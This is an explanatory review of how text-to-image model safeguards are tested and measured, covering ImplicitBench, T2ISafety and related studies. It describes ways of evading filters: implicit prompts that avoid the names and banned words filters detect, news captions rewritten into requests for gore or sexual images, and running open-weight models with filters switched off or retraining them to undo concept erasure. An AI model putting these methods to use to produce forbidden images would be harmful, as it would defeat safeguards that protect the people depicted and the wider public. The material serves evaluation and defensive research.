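# Testing text-to-image models for restricted symbols, images of real public figures, and sexual or violent content

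## What is tested and how failure is counted

A text-to-image model, such as Stable Diffusion, Midjourney or the image generator in ChatGPT, is a computer program that generates a picture from a written request, called a prompt. These programs can depict most things that appear often enough in their training pictures, including things that the law or their makers' rules forbid, such as an extremist emblem, a real actor in a scene that never happened, or a sexual or gory image. Developers add safeguards to stop such output. To test the safeguards, researchers and developers send a model many prompts, check the resulting pictures, and measure how often a forbidden one gets through. Reliability here means how consistently the safeguards work, not how good the pictures look.

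Published failure rates range from under 1% to over 90%. Much of that spread comes from choices about what to test and what to divide the number of failures by.

### How a request becomes an image

Most current models work by removing noise. *OPSD-Erase* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how the program starts from random noise and repeatedly applies a learned correction, which depends on the prompt, until a clean picture remains. The two main families, diffusion models and flow-matching models, both work this way but calculate the correction differently. Some newer systems build the picture piece by piece in sequence, much as a chatbot builds a sentence. *UniSAFE* (Lee, Cho and colleagues, 2026) counts these among the "unified" models, which handle text and images in one system. OpenAI moved towards this design in March 2025, when it built image generation into its chat model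 GPT-4o. Its *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) describes the change from the earlier DALL·E 3 series.

A safeguard can act on the training data, the model itself, the prompt, or the finished image. Black Forest Labs' *Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026) describes how the company, which makes the FLUX models, removes nude and pornographic pictures and known child sexual abuse material from its training data. A model trained on few such examples has less material to reproduce or recombine into an unlawful picture.

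Developers can also change the model itself through further training, for example by concept erasure. In Zheng and colleagues' version, the edited model is trained to make the same correction for a forbidden prompt that a frozen copy of the original model makes for a harmless one. If the two corrections match at every step of the loop, the forbidden prompt produces a harmless picture.

The prompt filter and the image filter are separate from the model. The prompt filter blocks requests that break the rules, before any image is generated. The image filter withholds finished pictures that break the rules. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes both, along with training-data filtering and a check on any pictures the user uploads.

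### A bare model and a finished product

A safeguard's position matters a great deal once a developer releases an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download. Users run the program on their own machines and can leave out filters that are separate from the parameters. Black Forest Labs acknowledges this and adds that a developer who finds a weakness after release cannot withdraw every copy. Safeguards inside the parameters remain in the downloaded model, but retraining may undo them. Zheng and colleagues exclude retraining from the attacks they defend against because it can bring an erased concept back.

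A commercial product combines a model with filters, so its failure rate can be much lower than the model's. For its *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026), OpenAI generated 3,112 images from prompts it had written to provoke violations. Its automated grader found that 685 of them broke the rules, a failure rate of 22.0% for the model alone. The image filter caught 598 of those, and the prompt filter caught 529, including 60 that the image filter had missed. The remaining 27 got past both filters, so the product's failure rate was about 0.9%.

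The product also has a "thinking" mode, which reasons about a request before drawing and which OpenAI trained to turn adversarial requests into safe ones. Only 6.7% of its images broke the rules before filtering. The filters caught 87.5% of those, compared with 96.1% in the standard mode, which left a final failure rate of 0.8%, almost the same as in the standard mode. Two products can therefore have the same final failure rate even if one relies much more on its filters than the other.

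Researchers test the model alone or the whole deployed system, depending on their question. *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (2026) reports tests with all external safety mechanisms switched off, to measure the underlying model's tendencies. Hoag, Modas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Intellectual Property Guardrails of Generative Image Models*, tested commercial systems as deployed and used "model" to mean the whole system. They tested fourteen models in March 2026. The three open-weight models, which they ran locally, refused nothing, while the eleven commercial ones refused between roughly 1% and 50% of prompts. A ranking that mixes the two kinds compares models without filters to models with them, so the gap between them can't be attributed to the models alone.

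Zheng and colleagues cite a study of 40.6 million images from Civitai, a site for open models and their output, in which the share flagged as "not safe for work" rose from 41% in January 2023 to 80% in December 2024. Those percentages reflect what users chose to make and share. They are little help in estimating how often a model fails when someone asks for forbidden content, because nobody counted the requests.

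### The three classes of content

The division into symbols, public figures and unsafe scenes comes from ImplicitBench, a benchmark that Yang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, built around implicit prompts. An implicit prompt describes its target without naming it. For example, instead of "Eiffel Tower", it describes an iron lattice tower in France that symbolises the romance of Paris. Implicit prompts matter for safety because they contain none of the names or banned words that a filter searches for. Yang and colleagues concede that what counts as implicit depends partly on the reader's culture.

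Their symbols are general ones that are fine to draw, such as well-known landmarks, dishes, festivals and logos. A model succeeds if it turns the description into a recognisable Eiffel Tower, for example, so a high score indicates good understanding.

A restricted symbol is one whose depiction a law or usage policy limits, such as extremist insignia or a protected cartoon character. In tests for these symbols, a recognisable picture counts as a failure rather than a success. The same kind of picture can be scored differently depending on the purpose of the test. Yang and colleagues count a McDonald's logo as successful comprehension, whereas Hoag and colleagues, who were testing for protected content, treat recognisable company logos as something a guardrail might be expected to stop.

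General symbols are still useful in a safety test as a kind of control. A model that cannot work out what a description refers to will also produce few restricted symbols, so its low failure rate reflects incompetence. Lee and colleagues raise the same problem with their own risk scores, which do not distinguish a well-aligned model from one that merely fails to follow instructions.

The second class is public figures, meaning real people well known enough for a model to have learned their likeness. The concern is a recognisable picture made without the person's consent, but tests differ in what they count as a failure. Hoag and colleagues count any recognisable celebrity. OpenAI's categories for Images 2.5 include the narrower "fabricated or compromising depictions of real people".

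NSFW, for "not safe for work", is the loosest of the three labels. Yang and colleagues apply it to violent, disturbing and hateful images as well as sexual ones, and *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* includes political content in its list of unsafe categories. *Robust and Generalizable Safety Steering for Text-to-Image Diffusion Transformers* (Xue, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested the open-weight model FLUX.1 Dev on seven categories of harmful prompt. Its detectors flagged 16.5% of images for the sexual prompts and 35.7% for the "shocking" ones, so an overall NSFW rate depends on how many prompts of each category the test includes.

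### Three rates

Suppose a tester sends Q prompts, asks for one image per prompt, gets G images back, and finds that H of them contain the forbidden content. (Finding H is itself a source of error, since the program that labels the images makes mistakes.) Three rates follow:

- generation rate = G / Q
- unsafe share = H / G
- failure rate = H / Q = (G / Q) × (H / G)

The refusal rate, the share of prompts that the system declines, usually appears alongside them. Three invented systems show how easily one of these figures can mislead without the others.

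| | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts (Q) | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Refusals | 900 | 20 | 20 |
| Images (G) | 100 | 980 | 980 |
| Forbidden images (H) | 30 | 49 | 588 |
| Unsafe share (H/G) | 30% | 5% | 60% |
| Failure rate (H/Q) | 3% | 4.9% | 58.8% |

System B's unsafe share is one-sixth of System A's, even though B produced 49 forbidden images from the same thousand prompts and A produced only 30. A's share is higher because it refused many prompts, which left fewer images to divide by. The refusal rate can also mislead. Systems B and C both refuse 2% of prompts, but C produces twelve times as many forbidden images because B's model usually answers a bad request with a harmless picture and C's model does not.

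Some real image generators resemble System C. *FVH-Bench* (2026) tested eleven generators with requests for images that support a misuse without looking overtly harmful. The generators refused 2.45% of the requests on average, and for seven of them, more than half of the assessed images scored as harmful.

Hoag and colleagues sort every prompt into one of three outcomes, which are a refusal, an image without the target, and an image with it. Their main measure, the "IP occurrence rate" (IP for intellectual property), is the share of all prompts that produce an image with the target, so it is a failure rate. They illustrate the outcomes with 56 attempts per target, using four prompts on each of fourteen models. For Wonder Woman, the models refused 15 times, showed her 40 times, and produced one image without her. For the actor Daniel Craig, they refused only 7 times and showed his likeness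 19 times, and the other 30 images showed somebody else or nobody in particular. Wonder Woman therefore had about twice as many refusals as Craig and also about twice as many failures. The researchers picked these examples for display, so the exact numbers matter little, but they show that a high refusal rate does not prove a low failure rate.

OpenAI's results for Images 2.5 also show that two categories can have similar failure rates but very different unsafe shares. For sexual prompts, the main model gave a safe picture 10.4% of the time, the safeguards blocked 89.1%, and 0.52% ended in a forbidden picture. For political prompts, the figures were 90.4%, 9.2% and 0.35%. The failure rates are close, but about 4.8% of the sexual-category pictures that got through were forbidden, against 0.4% of the political ones. The counts are small. The published percentages for sexual prompts fit a set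 of 193, in which 0.52% would be a single image, and OpenAI reports that none of the differences in forbidden pictures shown between the new models and Images 2.0 were statistically significant.

Many papers report only an "attack success rate", and the denominator is not clear from the name. Lee and colleagues define it as a fraction of generated outputs. Xue and colleagues report two versions, one per image and one per prompt.

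None of these rates measures how often a system refuses permitted requests. OpenAI (2025) tested 4o image generation on prompts from outside testers, comparing its filters alone with the filters plus refusals by the chat model. Adding the refusals raised the score for avoiding forbidden output from 0.955 to 0.971 but cut the score for fulfilling permitted requests from 0.941 to 0.856, a drop about five times as large as the gain.

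A request may produce no image because the model refuses it, because a server times out, or because the tester has sent too many requests too quickly. If 1,000 prompts yield 880 images, 70 refusals and 50 technical errors, the generation rate is 88% and 12% of prompts produce no image, but the refusal rate is 7%. Refusals and technical errors can look alike to the tester. Lee and colleagues found that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 refused image requests only by blocking them at system level, which shows up as an error message or no output. Hoag and colleagues distinguished refusals from technical errors using the error codes that each service returns.

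Models sometimes fail to return images even for harmless prompts. *WeGenBench* (2026), a benchmark of general image quality, reports that OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 returned 1,982 images for 2,000 prompts about rendering text. It attributes such gaps to safety filters and copyright restrictions and leaves the missing images out of its averages. This is fair when measuring quality, but in a safety test it would change the result from the share of all prompts that produced an unsafe image to the share of returned images that were unsafe.

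### One image or many tries

So far each prompt has had one image, but real users run the same prompt again. A diffusion model starts from fresh noise each time, so a prompt that gave a harmless image once may give a forbidden one on the next try. Testers who generate several images per prompt can therefore report both a per-image rate, which is the share of all images that are forbidden, and a per-prompt rate, which is the share of prompts that produce at least one forbidden image.

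The per-prompt rate can be much higher than the per-image rate. With a per-image rate of 5% and ten independent tries, the chance that all ten images are harmless is 0.95^10, or about 60%, so the chance of at least one forbidden image is about 40%.

Ten tries on one prompt are not fully independent samples of a model's behaviour, because only the noise changes while the wording, the model and the filters stay the same. Some prompts almost always fail and others almost never do. Suppose the 5% average comes from two equal groups of prompts, one that fails 10% of the time and one that never fails. About 33% of prompts would then fail at least once in ten tries. If instead one prompt in twenty always fails and the rest never do, the figure is 5%, the same as with one try.

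Measurements by Xue and colleagues show how strong this clustering is. They generated ten images for each of 4,703 prompts, and their detectors flagged 24.7% of the images from FLUX.1 Dev. If every prompt had carried the same risk, about 94% of prompts would have produced at least one flagged image, but only 54% did. Nearly half of the prompts produced no flagged images, while the others produced between four and five each on average. For the sexual prompts alone, the same calculation gives about 84%, but the actual figure was 45%.

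A per-prompt rate means little without the number of tries, which varies from test to test. Xue and colleagues made ten images per prompt, Yang and colleagues made four, and Hoag and colleagues made two unless the system refused the first request.

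## A benchmark covering all three classes: ImplicitBench

ImplicitBench tested the same six models on all three classes of content. Yang and colleagues presented it in July 2024 at ICML, a large machine-learning conference. They argued that earlier benchmarks used only explicit prompts, which name what the model should draw, and so could reveal little about what happens when a user avoids the words that filters block. They wanted to know whether a model can draw a target from a description alone, and whether the description gets past safeguards that block the name.

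The ImplicitBench evaluation covered three open-weight models (Stable Diffusion 1.5, 2.1 and XL) and three commercial ones (Midjourney, DALL·E 2 and DALL·E 3). All six date from 2022 or 2023, so current products may do much better or worse than the rates below.

### Three sets of prompts

For general symbols, the researchers chose seven domains: landmarks, logos, architecture, clothes, food, art and festivals. They asked GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading language model, for the best-known examples in each domain and picked about 30 by hand. GPT-4 then described each example, such as the Eiffel Tower, without naming it, which produced over 200 prompts.

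Yang and colleagues created the prompts for public figures, a class they call "celebrity privacy", in much the same way. They chose about 30 people from each of ten occupations, including politicians, actors, poets and scientists, and had GPT-4 describe them. The roughly 300 descriptions rely much more on nationality, occupation and famous works than on looks. Few give enough physical detail to draw the person from, so a model can usually succeed only if it has learned both who the person is and what they look like.

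The NSFW prompts instead come from Lexica, a public site where people share image prompts. The researchers searched it for violent, pornographic, disturbing and hateful prompts, then dropped any that contained a word from an existing list of NSFW terms. More than 2,000 prompts remained, about four-fifths of the benchmark.

A tester can check whether the Eiffel Tower prompt produces the tower, but nobody wrote the Lexica prompts to hide a particular target, so they have no right answer to check. A user who wrote one may have wanted a gruesome picture or a harmless one that happened to match the search term. Yang and colleagues print two samples from the hateful category, and both plainly ask for a picture of a firearm without mentioning any group of people. This part of the benchmark measures how often a prompt that passes a word filter leads to a flagged image. That is useful because real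 users wrote the prompts, but it doesn't measure whether a model can recognise something unnamed.

At four images per prompt, a model that refused nothing would have made roughly 10,000 images.

### How the researchers scored the images

For the symbols, ImplicitBench used GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images, to judge whether each image showed the named target. GPT-4V sometimes reports things that aren't in an image, so people checked images too. The paper doesn't explain how many images they checked or how disagreements with GPT-4V were handled. The evaluation is also somewhat circular, because GPT-4 wrote the descriptions, GPT-4V judged the images, and DALL·E 3 incorporates GPT-4. If all three associate the same visual features with a festival, for example, DALL·E 3 has an advantage. The human check reduces this advantage by an unknown amount.

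For public figures, they used face verification, which decides by computer whether two images show the same person. Their program, ArcFace, turns a face into a long list of numbers, and two pictures of one person should give similar lists. The usual measure of similarity between two lists *a* and *b* is the cosine of the angle between them:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The similarity is 1 when the lists point in exactly the same direction and close to 0 for unrelated faces. Yang and colleagues compared the generated faces with five authentic photographs of each celebrity and counted a match when the similarity passed a threshold. They don't report the threshold or how they combined the five comparisons. A lower threshold would raise every rate, so the differences between models are more informative than the rates.

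ImplicitBench used two safety classifiers to check the images generated from its NSFW prompts. One is the checker that comes with Stable Diffusion. The other comes from an earlier study of unsafe images and also sorts the images it flags into categories. An image counted as unsafe if either classifier flagged it. This rule catches more unsafe images than either classifier would alone, but it also wrongly flags more harmless ones. If one classifier wrongly flags 5% of harmless images and the other 8%, the pair will wrongly flag between 8% and 13%, depending on how often both flag the same harmless image.

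### Results for symbols

The table below compares results from the three parts. A high number means success in the two symbol columns and a possible safety failure in the others.

| Model | All symbols | Logos only | Politicians | Actors | Singers | NSFW prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 81.56% | 36.00% | 61% | 71% | 50% | 33.38% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 83.33% | 48.14% | 76% | 57% | 36% | 30.05% |
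| Stable Diffusion XL | 83.54% | 40.74% | 78% | 64% | 72% | 30.53% |
| Midjourney | 84.90% | 55.55% | 72% | 80% | 54% | 27.37% |
| DALL·E 2 | 83.65% | 35.84% | 45% | 33% | 18% | 13.27% |
| DALL·E 3 | 89.03% | 61.11% | 51% | 42% | 18% | 17.75% |

All six models scored well on symbols overall, and five of them scored within 3.4 percentage points of each other. They all did much worse on logos, where the best score was 61.11%. Each model's unweighted average across the other six domains was between 90% and 95%. Yang and colleagues attribute the low logo scores to logos being varied and abstract.

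The easier domains may also require less recognition. A model that follows a good description of a dish will usually produce that dish, even if it never connects the description with a name. But a logo has one exact shape, so a loose illustration of its description is wrong. The logo column may therefore better indicate whether a model can identify what a prompt refers to.

*TextTIGER* (2025) offers some support for this reading. It tested text encoders, the components that convert a prompt into numbers for the image model, on 5,009 descriptions that GPT-5 had reworded to remove the names. The encoders used in image models couldn't reliably identify the entity being described, but language models built for comparing sentences did much better.

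Yang and colleagues also compared symbol accuracy with two automatic measures, one of how well a picture matches its text and one of general image quality. Accuracy tended to rise with both. The researchers suggest that better models will handle implicit prompts better. This is plausible, but six models with such similar scores are weak evidence for it.

### Results for public figures

Politicians were among the easiest people to reproduce, with rates from 45% to 78%, while poets were among the hardest, at 13% to 50%. The simple average across the ten occupations is 34% for DALL·E 2, 38% for DALL·E 3, and between 46% and 58% for the other four models.

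Yang and colleagues attribute the DALL·E models' lower scores on real people to OpenAI's strict privacy rules. They noticed that both models often drew an invented person who fitted parts of the description. DALL·E 2 recognised about as many symbols as the Stable Diffusion models, and DALL·E 3 recognised more, so a general failure to understand descriptions can't explain their lower scores on people. The cause must be specific to real faces, but the experiment doesn't show whether it is a filter or a training set with fewer celebrities.

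The results vary by occupation more than one would expect from a privacy rule against depicting celebrities, which should cover athletes as well as singers. For singers, both DALL·E models scored 18%, while the other four models scored 36% to 72%. For athletes, DALL·E 2 scored 68%, the highest rate of all six models.

Some of the differences between occupations are probably due to chance. With 30 people in a group and a rate near 50%, the 95% margin of error is about 18 points either way if the four images of each person succeed or fail together, and about 9 points if the images are independent. The true margin is somewhere in between, and many of the differences are smaller than that.

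The groups may have been even smaller. The six rates for musicians are 25%, 33%, 33%, 33%, 50% and 25%, which would all fit a group of twelve. That would be an odd coincidence if there were 30 musicians with four pictures of each. The table of occupations also has two columns headed "writer" and none for directors, so one of the "writer" columns is probably mislabelled.

The averages across all ten occupations are steadier. If the groups held about 300 people in total, the 24-point gap between DALL·E 2 and Stable Diffusion XL is far too large to be chance, while the gap of about 8 points between DALL·E 3 and Stable Diffusion 1.5 is borderline.

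"Privacy" is also an odd label for much of what this part measured. Yang and colleagues list twenty sample celebrities, and fifteen of them had died before the study, including the only two politicians, George Washington and Abraham Lincoln. A fake portrait of Washington might mislead somebody, but it doesn't expose his private life. The results don't separate the living from the dead, so readers can't tell how often the models reproduced someone the picture could harm.

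Six of the twenty people, among them Isaac Newton and the eighth-century poet Li Bai, also complicate the scoring because they died before photography existed. Their five "authentic photographs" must have been paintings, engravings or something similar. A match therefore means the model reproduced a familiar portrait, which may be easier or harder than producing a likeness from photographs.

Yang and colleagues found slightly higher rates for men than for women, and they mention earlier speculation that training data contain more men. But they did not adjust for fame or occupation, and seventeen of the twenty sample celebrities are men. A set with more male politicians and more female poets would produce a gender gap even if the models treated men and women alike. The first version of the paper, *Towards Implicit Prompt For Text-To-Image Models* (2024), omits the comparison but otherwise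 has the same results.

### Why fame raises likeness

The most durable finding is that the models reproduced the more famous celebrities more often. Yang and colleagues sorted celebrities into high, medium and low fame by counting the search-engine results for each. The suggested reason for the pattern is that famous people appear more often in the training data.

Verma, Rassin and colleagues (2024) measured that link directly in *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?*. They studied three versions of Stable Diffusion, including the 1.5 and 2.1 models in ImplicitBench, because their training pictures are public. Ideally, they would have trained a model repeatedly with different numbers of pictures of one person, but they estimated that this would cost around $10 million for a single person or art style. Instead, they compared different people within one trained model.

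They assembled a set of 400 celebrities and a set of 400 politicians, ranging from obscure to very famous. For each person, they found training pictures whose captions included the name, then used face recognition to discard those that didn't show the person. This was important because, on average, only about 60% of the pictures with a given name or art style in the caption showed it. They then generated 1,000 images per person, scored their similarity to the training pictures, and ordered the people by number of training pictures. Finally, they used an algorithm to look for the point where the similarity scores jumped.

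The jump came at 200 to 600 pictures, depending on the model and on whether the subject was a face or an art style. Below that, the model generally failed to imitate the subject. The method assumes that nothing besides the number of pictures makes famous people easier to imitate, and that every picture contributes equally. Verma and colleagues acknowledge that these assumptions may not always hold, so the threshold is approximate.

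Alper, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *NAMESAKES*, found the same relationship between fame and likeness in two versions of Stable Diffusion XL and two of FLUX.1. They chose 1,269 people from English Wikipedia, from global stars to people whose pages hardly anyone reads, and measured fame by page views. They gave each model the person's name and compared the resulting faces with a real photograph. The correlation between fame (on a logarithmic scale) and likeness was between 0.36 and 0.53. Fame therefore accounts for about 13% to 28% of the variation in likeness, which is a clear effect but too weak to predict likeness well for any one person.

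Alper and colleagues also invented a similar-looking name for each person, such as "Jolie Fuster" for Jodie Foster. When a model hasn't learned a name, it generates a plausible face, and these faces vary more from one attempt to the next. For the least famous tenth of the real people, a statistical test based on the generated faces could hardly distinguish the real names from the invented ones, apparently because the models were generating made-up faces for these people too.

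Both of these studies used names. With an implicit prompt, the model must first connect the description with the person. Fame probably helps with this too, because captions mention famous people's works and nicknames more often. Hoag and colleagues, who mixed named and described targets, also found recognisable images 1.7 times as often for the more popular characters, celebrities and logos as for the less popular ones. Refusals were only 1.2 times as frequent for the popular targets, so the guardrails did little to offset the effect. They warn that their detector is better at recognising famous targets, which may exaggerate the difference. Alper and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing every face with a photograph of the right person.

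### Results for sexual and violent images

The share of results for the NSFW prompts that counted as unsafe ranged from 13.27% for DALL·E 2 to 33.38% for Stable Diffusion 1.5. With over 2,000 prompts, sampling error is at most about two points either way, but it is harder to tell what the percentages mean.

Midjourney is less safe than both DALL·E models in the paper's table, where its figure of 27.37% is well above theirs. It isn't safer than both in any single category either. Yet Yang and colleagues write in their summary of findings that Midjourney is safer than the DALL·E models because it detects subtler hints of unsafe content.

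Midjourney's failure rate across all prompts might still be lower if it refused many more of them and the percentages refer only to the images it returned. But it would have had to refuse more than half of all prompts to get below DALL·E 2, and more than 35% to get below DALL·E 3, even if the DALL·E models refused nothing. The paper reports no refusal rates, and the figures it does publish contradict the claim.

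Midjourney's high figure also depends heavily on one classifier. Stable Diffusion's checker flagged 6.25% of Midjourney's images, 6.54% of DALL·E 2's and 4.90% of DALL·E 3's. The second classifier labelled 18.53% of Midjourney's images as violent, against 4.75% and 9.24% for the DALL·E models. Midjourney may have drawn more violence, or its dramatic style may have set off the classifier. Someone would have to look at the images to find out.

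It is also unclear whether the reported rates are percentages of prompts or of images. In the method section, a prompt counts as a success for the attacker if a classifier flags an image, but the table's title refers to the percentage of unsafe images. If 33.38% of Stable Diffusion 1.5's images were flagged, and every prompt carried the same risk, about 80% of prompts would have produced at least one flagged image in four tries. If 33.38% is instead the share of prompts, the share of images flagged could be as low as 8.3%.

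Another weakness in the comparison between open and commercial models is that the researchers evidently ran Stable Diffusion 1.5 without its built-in filter. That filter is the same checker they used for scoring, and it flagged 14.49% of the model's images, so it would have blocked those images if it had been on. The unsafe figure would then have dropped from 33.38% to 18.89%, close to DALL·E 3's 17.75%. This estimate favors Stable Diffusion, because its remaining images could fail only the second classifier, but it shows how much of the gap could come from a filter that the user can switch off.

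Yang and colleagues argue that existing safety checkers miss many of the images from their prompts, especially when the unsafe part is small or near the edge of the picture. Their examples are the two classifiers that produced their own results, so if they are right, the true rates are higher than the published ones, before subtracting the harmless images the classifiers wrongly flagged. They propose training better checkers on the missed images, rewriting risky prompts automatically, and asking users to clarify ambiguous requests, but they report no tests of these ideas.

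In the NSFW tests, prompts without any listed word produced flagged images on all three commercial services, so a word filter was not enough. The benchmark has no explicit versions of the same requests, so the results don't show that implicit prompts are more dangerous than explicit ones.

### Later tests with described targets

Hoag and colleagues made that comparison in March 2026 for logos, fictional characters and celebrities, but not for NSFW content. Their study is the closest thing to a rerun of ImplicitBench on newer models. For each of 201 targets, they wrote prompts that included the name and had a language model write others that only described the target's appearance. The similarly named *IMPLICIT-Bench* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models fall back on social stereotypes.

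Naming the target worked better on average than describing it. About 50% of the named prompts led to a recognisable image, against 27% to 28% of the described ones, which is still often enough to matter. Describing a target instead of naming it therefore loses some accuracy. The exceptions were the three strictest products, two from Amazon and one from Runway. They refused about 80% of named prompts but far fewer described ones, so the two kinds of prompt led to a recognisable image about equally often.

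Hoag and colleagues' results for celebrities were very different from ImplicitBench's. Only 7% to 8% of the celebrities they described were recognisable, compared with 31% to 34% of the logos. The wording of the prompts probably explains much of the difference. Hoag and colleagues described people's appearance, and they concede that some descriptions were generic. A strong jaw and blue eyes fit thousands of men, whereas the title of a famous film or album may point to only one person.

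Both studies tested DALL·E 3, and the results suggest how much a study's design matters. The model's rate for described logos was 61.11% in ImplicitBench and 14% to 15% in the later test, while its rate for celebrities fell from an average of 38% to 2%. Refusals can't explain the drop for logos, because DALL·E 3 refused only 1% to 6% of those prompts. The scoring may explain part of it. Yang and colleagues asked GPT-4V whether an image showed a particular target, which encourages a yes, while Hoag and colleagues had their detector name whatever it recognised without a hint. OpenAI may also have changed the product between the two studies.

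*GIR-Bench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) extends the harmless part of the benchmark. The researchers had GPT-4o describe 300 animals, plants and places without naming them, and checked by hand that each description fitted only one. They then scored the generated pictures by their similarity to real photographs. For places, OpenAI's GPT-Image-1 scored 0.80, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image 0.77, and the open-weight Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large 0.44. These similarity scores can't be compared directly with the success rates of 81% to 89% in ImplicitBench, but they suggest that the leading commercial models had become much better than many open ones at working out what a description refers to.

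Developers have good reasons to want this ability, and some benchmarks reward it even for real people. *T2I-ReasonBench* (2025) has an "entity reasoning" category, in which the model must infer whom or what the prompt refers to. In one example, the correct answer is a recognisable picture of Elon Musk, whom the prompt identifies only by his job.

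## Benchmark experiments on sexual and violent imagery

ImplicitBench's unsafe rates of 13% to 33% came from prompts without the usual banned words. Most other benchmarks use prompts that request sexual or violent images more openly, and some of their unsafe rates are far higher.

In *Unsafe Diffusion* (2023), an early test of this kind, Qu, Shen and colleagues gave four models harmful prompts from Lexica, the anonymous message board 4chan, and a set of templates. Between 15.83% and 50.56% of the resulting images were unsafe, compared with about 0.5% for harmless prompts.

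### T2ISafety

In *T2ISafety*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2025) tried to cover the full range of harms found in regulations and companies' usage policies. Their taxonomy has three domains (toxicity, privacy and fairness), split into 12 tasks and 44 categories. Toxicity includes sexual content, violence, hate, humiliation, illegal activity and disturbing images. Privacy includes public figures, identity documents and intellectual property. They drew most of their 2,669 test prompts from public collections of requests people had typed into image and video generators. Most of the toxicity and privacy tasks have about 300 prompts each, but identity documents have only 50.

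The researchers switched off the models' safety checkers and scored the images with ImageGuard, a classifier they had trained on their own collection of about 68,000 human-labelled images. Because no filter blocked any images, the share rated unsafe is also the failure rate.

Across fifteen models, the unsafe rate on the toxicity prompts ranged from 17.4% for Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL) to 63.7% for VILA-U, a unified model. On the privacy prompts, it ranged from 25.8% for Show-o, another unified model, to 66.0% for Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. Stable Diffusion 3 Medium produced an unsafe image for 81.3% of the prompts about public figures, compared with 37.9% for SDXL. Stable Diffusion 3 is newer than SDXL, and Li and colleagues conclude that a newer version isn't necessarily safer.

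Averages also hide large differences between tasks. Of the twelve models with detailed results, PixArt-α, a small open-weight model, had the lowest unsafe rate for sexual prompts (4.3%) and the highest for violent prompts (62.3%).

The benchmark also roughly measures how much concept erasure helps. Li and colleagues applied four erasure methods to Stable Diffusion 1.5, and the unsafe rate on the toxicity prompts fell from 47.3% to between 20.1% and 35.8%, depending on the method. The best method, MACE, cut the rate for sexual prompts from 60.9% to 10.1%, but 23.9% of violent prompts still produced an unsafe image.

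These figures need some caution because the paper's tables are inconsistent. One gives Stable Diffusion 1.5 an unsafe rate of 45.7% on the hate prompts and another gives 3.1%. The detailed rates for PixArt-α average 38% unsafe, but the summary table lists 50%. These discrepancies probably don't account for large gaps between models, but they may account for small ones.

### News captions rewritten as harmful prompts

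T2ISafety used ImageGuard for scoring, while Giakoumoglou, Schinas and Papadopoulos (2026) used people in *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models*. They tested what someone with a home graphics card and no special skill could produce. They had an open-weight language model rewrite captions of real news photographs, turning each one into a request for sexual content, gore, harmful stereotypes, self-harm or hate speech, and kept the unaltered captions as a control.

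They then ran the prompts on five open-weight models with the external filters off. SDXL, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and FLUX.1-dev were standard releases. AbsoluteReality and Juggernaut-XL are versions that hobbyists retrained and advertise as able to make NSFW images.

Eight annotators rated 1,500 images, 50 for each combination of model and prompt type. Every image received at least four ratings on a scale of no, mild, moderate and extreme, and the average rating set the label. Images labelled mild or higher counted as unsafe.

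Gore prompts produced violent images 89.2% of the time, and sexual prompts produced sexual images 47.6% of the time. The rates were 46.0% for hate speech, 43.6% for stereotypes and 34.5% for self-harm. In every category, over 96% of the control images were safe, and 99.6% of them contained no violence. The models were the same and their filters were off in both cases, so the difference came from the wording of the prompts. *Unsafe Diffusion* found a similar pattern three years earlier.

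Excluding mild images lowers the rate of unsafe images from 46.0% to 27.6% for hate speech, but only from 47.6% to 38.4% for sexual content and from 89.2% to 85.2% for gore. The rates count only the kind of harm that the prompt asked for. Self-harm prompts had the lowest rate with mild images included, at 34.5%, but 71.9% of their images contained violence.

The annotators agreed well about sex and violence. Giakoumoglou and colleagues measured this with Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for the agreement that guessing would produce:

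kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was 0.85 for both sexual content and violence, 0.80 for self-harm, 0.62 for stereotypes and 0.61 for hate speech. All eight annotators were Greek, which probably matters little for recognising blood but could matter a lot for recognising another country's stereotypes or coded symbols.

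The next table compares the annotators' results with those of two commercial moderation tools, one from OpenAI and one from Amazon. The annotators' figures come from the 50 images in each cell, and the tools' figures come from the full set of generated images.

| Model | Sexual prompts: people | Sexual: OpenAI tool | Gore prompts: people | Gore: OpenAI tool | Gore: Amazon tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
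| FLUX.1-dev | 66% | 10.4% | 94% | 53.8% | 68.9% |
| AbsoluteReality | 54% | 45.8% | 84% | 19.6% | 60.9% |
| Juggernaut-XL | 50% | 32.6% | 96% | 76.8% | 75.5% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 36% | 10.4% | 98% | 33.2% | 76.6% |
| SDXL | 32% | 10.6% | 74% | 57.6% | 56.3% |

With 50 images, a rate of 66% has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points either way. FLUX.1-dev's lead over SDXL on sexual prompts is too large to be chance, but its lead over AbsoluteReality could be chance.

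Sampling error can't explain the gap between 66% and 10.4%, though. FLUX.1-dev was the most likely of the five models to produce sexual images according to the human labels, but tied for the least likely according to OpenAI's tool. Perhaps most of its sexual images were suggestive or showed only partial nudity, which the annotators counted as sexual and the tool did not flag. Giakoumoglou and colleagues conclude from the tool's figures that the hobbyist models are more likely to produce sexual content. The human labels support this only weakly, since the two hobbyist models average 52% and the three standard ones 45%.

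The paper also says the two tools agree on how the models rank for gore, but in its figures Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large ranks first of the five in Amazon's results and fourth in OpenAI's. The annotators ranked it first, finding violence in 49 of its 50 images.

Giakoumoglou and colleagues also compared the tools directly with the human labels. When OpenAI's tool flagged an image as sexual, it was right 98.2% of the time, but it flagged only 30.4% of the sexual images. Amazon's tool flagged 70.7% of them, but about a third of its flags were wrong. Google's open-weight ShieldGemma did no better than chance. Violent images were easier to detect. OpenAI's tool found 68.6% of them and Amazon's found 63.4%, and about 93% of each tool's flags were correct.

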